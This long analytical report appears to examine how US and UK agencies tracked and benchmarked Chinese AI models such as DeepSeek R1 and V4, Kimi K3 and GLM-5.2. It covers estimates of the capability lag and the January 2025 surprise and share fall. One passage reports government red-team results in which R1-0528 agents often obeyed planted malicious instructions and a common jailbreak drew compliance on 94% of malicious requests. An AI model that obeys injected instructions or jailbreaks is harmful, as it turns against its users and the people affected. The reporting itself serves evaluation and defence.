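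The limits on Chinese databases don't affect DeepSeek's main papers, which are in English and on international sites, and several Chinese companies still release their models' weights. But Alibaba has kept its top Qwen-Max models closed while releasing smaller ones. Outsiders can send questions to a closed model but can't inspect its weights, and its developer has less reason to publish the design. Even so, analysts have far more to work with than in the early 1960s, when the CIA relied on refugees in Hong Kong and smuggled newspapers to follow conditions in China.

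### Between an internal success and its publication

A model is hardest to assess when it works but nobody outside the company has seen it. DeepSeek must have had an early version of R1 working before it put the preview online on 20 November 2024, but it has not said how long before. During that time, an outsider without an intercept or an inside source would have had little evidence beyond the published algorithm and the company's hiring.

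Outsiders could query the preview directly. V3, which followed in December, was a subtler clue because it had learned some of its reasoning from an R1-type model. An unexplained jump in a released model's abilities can therefore point to a better, unreleased one. Scher proposes looking for such jumps to enforce limits on research, but warns that nobody can yet predict well how a developer's inputs affect a model's abilities. A jump is a reason to investigate further, but it proves little by itself.

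A company that intends to sell a model has to show it to customers before long, but a model for internal use leaves fewer signs. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that outsiders could roughly judge a widely used system from its economic effects. A secret system is harder to judge, and they single out AI development and cyber operations as important uses that might escape notice. Baker and colleagues add that even if a company's progress visibly sped up, outsiders might struggle to tell whether AI or ordinary research was responsible.

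Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that countries can probably see a good deal of each other's AI projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of chips, though this could change. It is plausible that countries can detect a project, but doubtful that they can see its results. Barnett and Scher themselves list measuring America's lead among the open research questions.

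### Whether these methods could expose a secret project

Several of these researchers want governments to use the same sources to enforce a future treaty limiting AI development. They base their confidence on quite different kinds of support.

| Method | What its proponents expect | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Insiders would report covert projects | A US programme against financial fraud, which has paid over $2 billion since 2010 |
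| Espionage | Agencies would find undeclared projects | Experience with secret weapons programmes |
| Tracking researchers | Few people have the skills, so their movements could give a project away | Estimates of the number of experts |
| Financial tracking | A covert project might leave a "substantial money trail" | The high cost of large AI projects; bribery and money-laundering cases |

The best evidence from AI itself is about the size of projects. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and argue that so many people would find it hard to keep a secret. Suppose that each insider has a 0.5% chance of disclosing a project in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* insiders, the chance that at least one does so is

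1 − 0.995ⁿ,

which is about 76% for 287 people but under 10% for 20. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and real insiders don't act independently, because one arrest can frighten all of them. But the sum shows why a small, carefully vetted team would be a serious problem, as would AI systems that replaced most of the staff. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and espionage as unclear.

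Scher is more confident, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the best ways to find covert projects. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects whistleblowers from retaliation and gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. A researcher in China would have no such protection. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but China's new exit controls could make it hard to get a family out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, concedes that other countries might see rewards as paying their citizens to defect. DeepSeek's staff also had no violation to report, because training R1 broke no treaty.

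The argument for using espionage to track AI rests mostly on its record with weapons programmes. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services. Scher accepts that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres leave a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. The weapons record is also mixed. Scher cites a 2004 British government review that covered both the exposure of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network and the false belief that Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons. An agency could similarly convince itself that China had a secret AI model that did not exist.

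The money trail Scher and Thiergart describe could plausibly reveal a large data centre, but is much less likely to reveal a new method. They rate human and financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year, but that rating covers whether states could use them, not how often they would succeed. They also write that it is unclear how effective intelligence would be if frontier development no longer needed much computing power.

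Wasil and colleagues call for exercises that examine how an adversary might evade detection. A test based on past releases would cost less. Organisers could give analysts only the evidence available before a certain date and ask them what a developer was about to release. The model would have to be obscure enough that the analysts didn't already know the answer.

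## Testing foreign models after release

Once a developer releases a model, foreign governments can measure its abilities directly instead of inferring them from papers, hiring and data centres. CAISI does most of the public testing for the United States, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it for Britain. Their tests have shown which Chinese claims are accurate, but not exactly how far Chinese models are behind. Estimates made in 2026 range from about two months to about ten, depending on the tests and the method.

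### Why a government runs the model itself

Developers choose which results to publish. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published scores on 35 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. K3 beat Opus 4.8, a model from the American company Anthropic, on 30 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A government can test a model on tasks the developer did not choose, including some the developer has never seen.

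Open weights make foreign models much easier to test. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from a public site and ran them on its own cloud servers. Z.ai, a Beijing company, therefore never saw the non-public test questions, which it could have used to train its next model, and could not change the model during the tests.

If a model's weights are not available, testers depend on somebody else's servers. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 after its launch on 16 July 2026 but before Moonshot released the weights, and they ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai also held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, to finish safety work. A government may therefore have to wait for the weights, the part of a release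 it most needs.

### How CAISI runs its tests

CAISI commits to a set of benchmarks before it sees the results, so it cannot drop the ones on which a Chinese model does well. CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro, DeepSeek's flagship model of April 2026, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public. One was PortBench, a CAISI-built test in which a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language. The other was a restricted set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test run by the ARC Prize Foundation.

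The testers then run the model with the developer's recommended settings and try to reproduce one of its published scores. For V4 they used the science test GPQA Diamond. If the scores match, a faulty installation is unlikely to explain a bad result on another test.

In the software and hacking tests, the model works as an agent, running programs and reading the results over many steps. CAISI gives every model the same agent software and the same budget, measured in weighted tokens:

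weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

An agent rereads the record of its work at every step, so its total input grows very quickly, and the formula gives rereading little weight. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 different ones, but processes 10 million in total, including rereading. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000 tokens, just under the limit of 500,000 for the software test SWE-bench Verified. Without a common limit, a model could score higher just by having more attempts.

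For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the leading American models with their outer safety filters switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is the right choice for measuring ability, but ordinary customers cannot use those versions.

### The ability-and-difficulty model

CAISI combines the results with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats the AI models as students and the tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

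*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its probability of success, *p*, is 50%. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), are e raised to the power θ − δ, where θ is ability and δ is difficulty, so a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. CAISI gives each field equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its field.

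On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day before V4, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, or a 93% probability. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, which would change that probability by only one or two percentage points.

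| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's expected chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

An easy test can therefore hide a large difference in ability, because both models solve nearly everything.

The method can also compare models that took partly different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. Its main weakness is that it gives each model a single ability score and assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but was far behind in hacking. Its score of 800 points is a compromise between the two, and weighting the fields differently would have changed it.

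To estimate the lag, CAISI plots the scores against release dates and fits a trend line for each country through the models that outscored all of that country's earlier ones. The Chinese line is about eight months behind the American one. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

### What the tests found

| Model | Released | Government result | Capability finding |
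|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (updated R1) | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Behind the best US models, most of all in software and hacking |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Best Chinese model at release; a modest gain on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2 of December 2025 |
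| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Well behind the best US models in hacking |

In September 2025, following the Action Plan, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described this as "DeepSeek trailing far behind". That was fair for hacking, where V3.1 solved 40% of the tasks on the Cybench test and GPT-5 solved 74%, but misleading for general knowledge, where V3.1 scored 89% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-5 scored 90%.

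The same evaluation covered security, which developers rarely report on. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

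CAISI's scores for the original R1 show why comparing scores from different testers is risky. On GPQA, CAISI measured 72.6%, close to the 71.5% DeepSeek had published, but on SWE-bench Verified it measured 25.4%, about half of DeepSeek's 49.2%. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, agent software and token limits, so the gap is not evidence that DeepSeek exaggerated.

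CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from late 2025, only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, although the results varied. Both models scored 40% on the hacking test Cybench, but on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, Kimi scored 51% and V3.1 scored 37%. More importantly for anyone tracking China, CAISI saw the release as a sign that more Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier. Kimi had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek-R1, so an analyst who judged models by their popularity might have overlooked it.

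**DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026.** DeepSeek's published results put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI got very different results on some of its tests.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software, non-public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, restricted) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
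| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six benchmarks and more than 30 points behind on the other three. DeepSeek's report featured none of those three, so its figures may all have been accurate and still have given too favourable a picture. The pattern could also mean that DeepSeek trained V4 heavily on the kinds of task in public benchmarks, but it doesn't prove this, because the three tests may be harder, and harder tests separate models more.

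V4 did better on price. On five of seven benchmarks, it cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability. In September 2025, CAISI had found that an American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

**GLM-5.2, July 2026.** Z.ai claimed that this model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench it scored 42%, well below the older Opus 4.6. In hacking, however, CAISI found it about equal to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Overall, it performed at a level similar to GPT-5.2, which implies a lag of about six months. The July benchmarks left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest tests, and added a new hacking test, so the two-month drop in the lag since V4 doesn't show that China caught up by that much.

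**Kimi K3, July 2026.** The British and American institutes tested K3 together and published within a week of its launch. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied mainly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%. The top American models averaged 76%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

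In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In one of its ten attempts, it completed the whole attack, which the testers estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders and a deliberate way in, so the result shows that K3 could attack small, poorly protected systems but doesn't show that it could break into a well-run bank. Its overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone and is quite uncertain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse on these tests than on general ones.

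### Why estimates of the lag differ

Researchers outside government have also estimated the lag, mostly by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. The blogger yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another index from the same company. Epoch AI has its own general index and a version for cybersecurity, which Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applied to GLM-5.3. UK AISI published its figures in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

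| Estimate by | Model and date | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Five fields, some tests non-public | 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro, at release | General index | 2.2 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January–May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
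| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General index | 3 months |

The choice of tests matters most. CAISI and yaroslavvb assessed the same model, but their estimates of its lag differed by almost six months. The statistical method does not explain this kind of disagreement, because the index Raschka used is also an item response theory estimate, according to Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, offers a better explanation. It found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. CAISI's eight months and the shorter estimates from general indexes fit that pattern.

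The lag also depends on the field, and Barry's estimate covers only cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list GPT-5.4, from March, at 157 and GPT-5.5, from April, at 162, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. They caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short hacking tasks but by almost seven on long simulated attacks. The evidence for the longer lag is weaker because UK AISI has fewer tests of long attacks.

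Researchers also use different rules to decide when one model has caught up with another. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. It resampled its benchmark data many times and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. On the same data, the average lag was four months under this rule and six months when the open model had to have the higher score.

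Even with exact scores, the estimated lag depends on which American model an analyst chooses for comparison. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 153.5. Its lag is more than eight months measured from GPT-5's release, but five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro's. Commenters on *How far behind are open models* found the same spread for V4 Pro, from five months to eight or nine.

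The dates explain much of the remaining difference. CAISI's figure is from May and Raschka's is from December, after Moonshot had released a much better model. Raschka counts the days since the release of the first publicly available closed model to reach the open model's score, so the lag grows every day until a better open model appears. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and the gap grew from 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, to 93 days on 3 December.

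Most of these researchers compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons give similar results as long as the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The results would differ if a Chinese company kept a much stronger model closed. That had not happened in Epoch's data by April 2026, when a preview of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, slightly below the open Kimi K2.6.

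### Objections to the estimates

Any fixed set of benchmarks eventually goes out of date. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that a test misleads when researchers apply it across several years. Item response theory partly addresses this by letting testers add harder tasks and link them to older ones through models that attempted both. But the new tasks may measure different skills, as the change in CAISI's benchmarks between May and July shows.

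CAISI's results also call for caution because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used them to promote American AI, and because outsiders can't check a test like PortBench. Choosing the benchmarks in advance is a partial safeguard. V4 was also well behind on the ARC puzzles, which CAISI does not control. CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese companies, such as V4's low cost and GLM-5.2's strength in hacking.

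The tests may also have understated what the Chinese models can do. UK AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up for them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai, so it used the prompt. Small changes like this could plausibly account for a few points on a benchmark, but not for a gap of more than 30 points.

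Other errors make the lag look too short. Epoch AI notes that its general index relies on public benchmarks, which open-weight developers may train for more aggressively. The index also leaves out unreleased models. Leading American companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, so the true lag behind them is probably longer than any published figure, unless Chinese companies do the same.

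The best figure to use depends on the purpose. Raschka's three months is a reasonable guide to how soon a business could get similar everyday performance from a free model. For officials worried about hacking or about tasks unlike those in the published tests, the six to eight months from Barry and CAISI is a better guide.

### Testing and advance notice

Testing can begin only once a model is available. CAISI published its evaluation of R1 more than eight months after the model's release, but has since become much faster, publishing its evaluation of V4 within a week. Even at that speed, a result on R1 would have come out on 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell.

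A series of tests can support a rough forecast. If Chinese models have trailed American ones by eight months for some time, officials can expect a Chinese equivalent of today's best American model in about eight months. But the lag can change suddenly. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, was 9.8 months behind on yaroslavvb's measure. Anyone who applied that lag to OpenAI's o1-preview would have expected a Chinese equivalent in July 2025. R1 arrived in January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview by Raschka's count.

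## Why R1 surprised officials and investors

Some US officials had received a fairly accurate forecast of when a competitor would match OpenAI's reasoning model. Before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it told senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Katrina Mulligan, who builds OpenAI's ties with the military and intelligence agencies, described this in a talk reported by the Washington Times. R1 came out a little over four months after o1-preview. Mulligan said the moment was still jarring for OpenAI, its competitors and the US government because they had not expected the first company to catch up to be Chinese.

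### Conflicting accounts

Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the intelligence community was "caught off guard", according to Mint's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025). Warner can read classified reports, so his view carries weight, but the quotation is too short to show what the agencies had missed. In his first public reaction, during the week of the market fall, he told reporters that he still had a lot of questions, including "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?", as Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) reported. Anyone could have downloaded and tested R1 by then, but Warner apparently had no official test result to cite.

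Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, gave a different impression after he left. He said his office had watched DeepSeek since about November 2023, when the company made its first release. He and Warner could both be right, because Buchanan's office used intelligence rather than producing it, and could have watched DeepSeek for a year without expecting it to match OpenAI. Each man also had some reason to remember events as he did, since Warner wanted more spying on Chinese companies and Buchanan was describing his own office's work.

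The Pentagon's early use of DeepSeek is weak evidence that officials knew what it could do. The Cipher Brief's opinion article infers that some national security staff did know, citing reports that Pentagon employees used the chatbot as early as autumn 2024. But according to a Bloomberg report, carried as The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), what military personnel began downloading that autumn, months before R1, was an earlier release of DeepSeek's code. Security teams weren't concerned because they hadn't realised it was Chinese. Staff used the new chatbot only in January 2025, for at least two days before the Pentagon moved to block it.

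Outside experts mostly think the agencies were surprised, though none of them cites an intelligence report. Amy Zegart, a specialist in technology and national security, said on a Hoover Institution (2025) podcast that R1 surprised markets, investors and the CIA, but none of Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed DeepSeek for a couple of years. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) similarly write in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that R1 shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers. They cite Zegart's interview, so their account is not fully independent of hers.

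In The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security*, Chip Usher, who directs intelligence work at the Special Competitive Studies Project, openly guessed that the intelligence community had not identified DeepSeek as close to a breakthrough. He had not seen the classified reporting and based his guess on how markets and policymakers had reacted.

### What people had not expected

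The company itself surprised many people in Washington. Brian Chau wrote in From the New World's *How DC Missed DeepSeek* that he never heard anyone there mention DeepSeek in 2024. Elizabeth Economy, the China specialist who interviewed Zegart for the Hoover Institution, recalled a meeting in California where she and some of the other China experts were surprised but the people from AI companies were not. Her account is hard to reconcile with Katrina Mulligan's description of a shock to OpenAI and its competitors, unless the companies had been following DeepSeek but expected an American rival to get there first.

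R1's capability was less surprising to people who knew the field. On 28 January, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that R1 was roughly comparable to o1 and that the United States had a lead of three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. OpenAI had given the previous administration almost the same range.

The reported cost alarmed people far more, partly because many mistook the cost of training V3, reported as less than $6 million, for the cost of R1. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, made the same mistake and also gave V3's release month as R1's. Meyer warned that the figure was incomplete, but many readers will have remembered only the number.

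Hardly anyone had predicted the public reaction. Mok reports that DeepSeek's app became the top free app on Apple's store in the United States and 51 other countries. Even an analyst who had correctly judged R1's abilities and cost would have had little reason to expect that or the accompanying stock-market fall.

### Four explanations for the officials' surprise

The process could have failed at any of several points. Agencies may not have collected the information, or analysts may have misjudged it. A sound judgment may not have reached the country's leaders, or they may have received it without taking it in.

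A lack of information is the least convincing explanation because DeepSeek had published so much. Angelo Calvello, writing in Institutional Investor, counts more than ten papers before the one on R1. Secret collection could have shown how well R1 was doing inside the company, but the November preview and V3's technical report had already revealed much of that. According to Newsio's *‘Terrifying’* (2025), Warner thinks the agencies still concentrate too much on foreign governments and militaries, and that they seriously expanded their spying on AI, chips and biotechnology only in the two or three years before December 2025. This makes it plausible that they had no secret source at DeepSeek, though they could have read its papers without one.

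Misjudgment is a more plausible explanation. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame a "failure of imagination" among China watchers, who assumed that better AI always needed better chips and did not consider that engineers who couldn't get the best chips might write software closely fitted to the ones they had. This explains well why V3's low cost was surprising, but it works less well for R1's reasoning, which came from reinforcement learning on only 512 chips.

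Jennifer Ewbank, a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation, described another bias in her interview with The Cipher Brief. She said many people in the national security community still thought of China as a country that steals technology, when it was also producing real innovation. Chau adds that the accepted view in Washington was that China was two years behind. An official who believed that would have found it hard to take a preview from a Hangzhou company seriously. Neither was describing what intelligence analysts had written about DeepSeek, though, and the analysts may have been better informed than the officials they wrote for.

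There is better evidence that knowledge was poorly shared with officials. OpenAI gave its forecast to the Biden administration, and DeepSeek released R1 on the day that administration left office. In Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025), Katrina Mulligan said the election and the change of president had disrupted contact between AI companies and officials for six months or more. The companies then had to restart the same conversations with new people. Langan Riekhof and Lin also blame too little contact between officials and researchers.

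The change of president explains less about the agencies. Most intelligence officers are career staff who stay when administrations change, and an incoming president normally receives the daily brief before taking office. An agency that had reached a firm judgment about DeepSeek could therefore have reported it.

Leaders may also have heard a good forecast and drawn the wrong conclusion. OpenAI had spoken of its competitors in general, and its own staff expected an American company to catch up first. An official could have remembered "four to six months" and assumed the competitor would be Google. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that leaders can be surprised despite a warning if it comes too early, seems improbable or arrives when they are occupied with more immediate threats. A White House in its last months would have been especially prone to this. But it was not ignoring China, since Biden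 tightened chip export rules shortly before leaving office.

The public evidence best fits a mixture of misjudgment and poor communication. Several people in and around the government each knew something important, but apparently nobody combined OpenAI's forecast with DeepSeek's preview and told the incoming leadership to expect a Chinese equivalent of o1 that winter. Only classified records could confirm this.

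| Possible failure | Records that would test it |
|---|---|
| Agencies did not collect the information | Collection requirements that named DeepSeek, and any reports that answered them |
| Analysts misjudged it | Estimates of how far Chinese developers were behind on reasoning models |
| The judgment did not reach leaders | Distribution lists, daily briefs and briefings for the incoming team |
| Leaders did not take it in | Notes of briefings, and any questions or orders that followed |

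The most revealing document would be an intelligence assessment written in the two months between R1's preview and its release. If analysts took the preview seriously in such an assessment, the fault lay mainly with how it was delivered or with its readers. The agencies would bear much more of the blame if they wrote nothing about the preview.

### Whether it was an intelligence failure

Tim Fist, who works on technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a research group, told a House subcommittee that DeepSeek's impact caught Washington off guard even though its research was available and its dependence on American chips was known (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, 2025). The government's first reaction therefore relied on DeepSeek's own account of what its models could do. Fist blamed a shortage of technical expertise and wanted a team that could predict the capabilities of unreleased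 models from papers, code and indirect signs.

R1 was also the second such surprise in under two years. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than US officials had thought possible. Warner used the words "caught off guard" about that chipmaker's progress too. This strengthens the critics' case, because the first surprise should have prompted the agencies to look harder at Chinese technology companies.

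R1 was arguably close to the expected trend. It arrived within the range OpenAI had given, whereas the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years before American intelligence expected it to. Fist himself called the popular comparison with Sputnik, the first satellite, technically misleading, because Sputnik was a dramatic leap, while DeepSeek's best work was about eight months behind the leading American models. Zegart called R1 a "near miss", meaning that the technology had surprised the United States but the country could still respond.

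V3's cost was further from the trend than R1's timing, though not by as much as the headlines suggested. Fist put it at about a tenth of the cost of equivalent American models from eight months earlier. Suppose that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling by a factor of four a year. Over eight months it would fall by a factor of

4^(8/12) ≈ 2.5,

which leaves another factor of four for DeepSeek's engineering to explain. That is an impressive result, and specialists would have wanted to know about it. But it is nothing like the ratio people got by comparing $6 million with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies were putting into AI.

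Hindsight bias makes the critics' case look stronger than it is, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The Cipher Brief's opinion article, which acknowledges the benefit of hindsight, cites Chinese press profiles from 2023 that described DeepSeek's ambition to build general AI and its 21,000-square-foot office. Calvello cites an obscure blog that called DeepSeek a "game-changer" in mid-2024. But plenty of companies had ambitious founders, large offices and admiring bloggers, and nobody now collects the praise for the ones that failed.

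A sign is useful if it is much more common among companies that are about to succeed than among the rest. Suppose an analyst in late 2024 was following 20 Chinese developers and expected exactly one of them to match o1 soon. Before any other evidence, the odds for each company were 1 to 19. If glowing profiles were twice as common among successful companies as among the rest, a profile would raise the odds to 2 to 19, or about 10%. If a working public preview of a reasoning model was 20 times as common, a preview alone would raise them to 20 to 19, or about 51%. These figures are invented, but they show why missing the November preview was a more serious mistake than missing the office.

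Experts who say R1 did not surprise them may have the same bias. Stanford's computer scientists told Zegart this a couple of weeks after the market fell. In November 2024, before R1's release, ChinaTalk described DeepSeek as the Chinese lab to watch, which is better evidence that people could see R1 coming.

The surprise over R1 looks like a modest failure of warning. From late November, a well-informed analyst could have told senior officials that a Chinese company would probably match o1 within months. The officials' reactions suggest that they received no such warning or did not absorb it. It is less clear that the intelligence agencies deserve most of the blame. Langan Riekhof and Lin caution that policymakers can use talk of failed warnings to deflect attention from their own lack of preparation.

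### Why shares fell on 27 January

Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value on 27 January. The Cipher Brief gives the fall as nearly 17%, which fits Nvidia's previous value of roughly $3.5 trillion better than Mok's 18% does. US shares as a whole lost more than $1 trillion, according to Meyer.

Investors learned little that day about how DeepSeek had built its models. V3's training cost had been public for a month, and R1 had been available for a week, including four full days of trading. Calvello points out that the Financial Times and Bloomberg had covered DeepSeek's low costs in mid-2024. He thinks investors were surprised because they believed the American lead was insurmountable, raising billions of dollars protected a company from competitors, and chip controls would hold China back. These beliefs help explain why share prices were vulnerable, but not why they fell that Monday.

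DeepSeek's sudden fame probably explains the timing. NPR's *Q&A* connects investors' shock to the app becoming the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. An investor who had read the V3 report in December had little reason to sell while everyone else remained unconcerned, because a share is worth what other people will pay for it. Once the app topped the charts, investors could assume that others had noticed too and might sell first. The contrast with American spending was also fresh, because Trump had announced Stargate, a privately funded plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure, only days earlier.

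Investors had two reasons to worry about demand for chips. If DeepSeek could train a good model with far fewer chips, other companies might buy fewer too. They might also decide that being first was no longer profitable. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Meyer that the market was reacting to the idea that a "fast follower" could capture much of the gain without the far larger investment needed at the frontier. He added that nobody knew whether this was true.

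The main counter-argument was the Jevons paradox, an economic theory that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. The number of chips the world needs is the amount of AI work people want done multiplied by the chips needed per unit of work. If efficiency improves tenfold and the price of AI falls in proportion, the world needs more chips only if people then want more than ten times as much AI work.

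| Growth in use after a tenfold price fall | Chips needed, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.3 times |
| 10 times | The same |
| 30 times | 3 times |

Cheaper AI therefore helps Nvidia only if use grows by more than the gain in efficiency. There was good reason to expect strong growth, since many businesses had barely begun to use AI and reasoning models like R1 need extra computing for every answer. But the Jevons argument only partly answers Trager's point about followers, because people could use far more AI while frontier companies, Nvidia's biggest customers, struggled to earn back what they had spent.

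Nvidia's 17% fall may have been rational. A drop of that size would follow if investors came to believe there was a one-in-three chance that the company would lose half its value. That was a pessimistic view of R1, but not absurd for people who had just heard of DeepSeek and could not yet tell what the $6 million covered.

Nvidia's shares rose by about 9% the next day, recovering a little under half of the 17% loss. US technology shares had only partly recovered by the end of the week, according to Froman. In July 2025, Nvidia became the first company to be worth $4 trillion. Many other things affected its share price in those months, but the fear that R1 had made large purchases of chips unnecessary had clearly not lasted.

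### The first weeks in Washington

Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry on the day of the fall, but welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the Biden administration had "sat on its hands" while China developed the technology. Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) noted, however, that Biden had repeatedly restricted China's access to advanced chips, and that DeepSeek had obtained some of its chips before those restrictions took effect. Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz faulted Biden's AI policies for holding American companies back.

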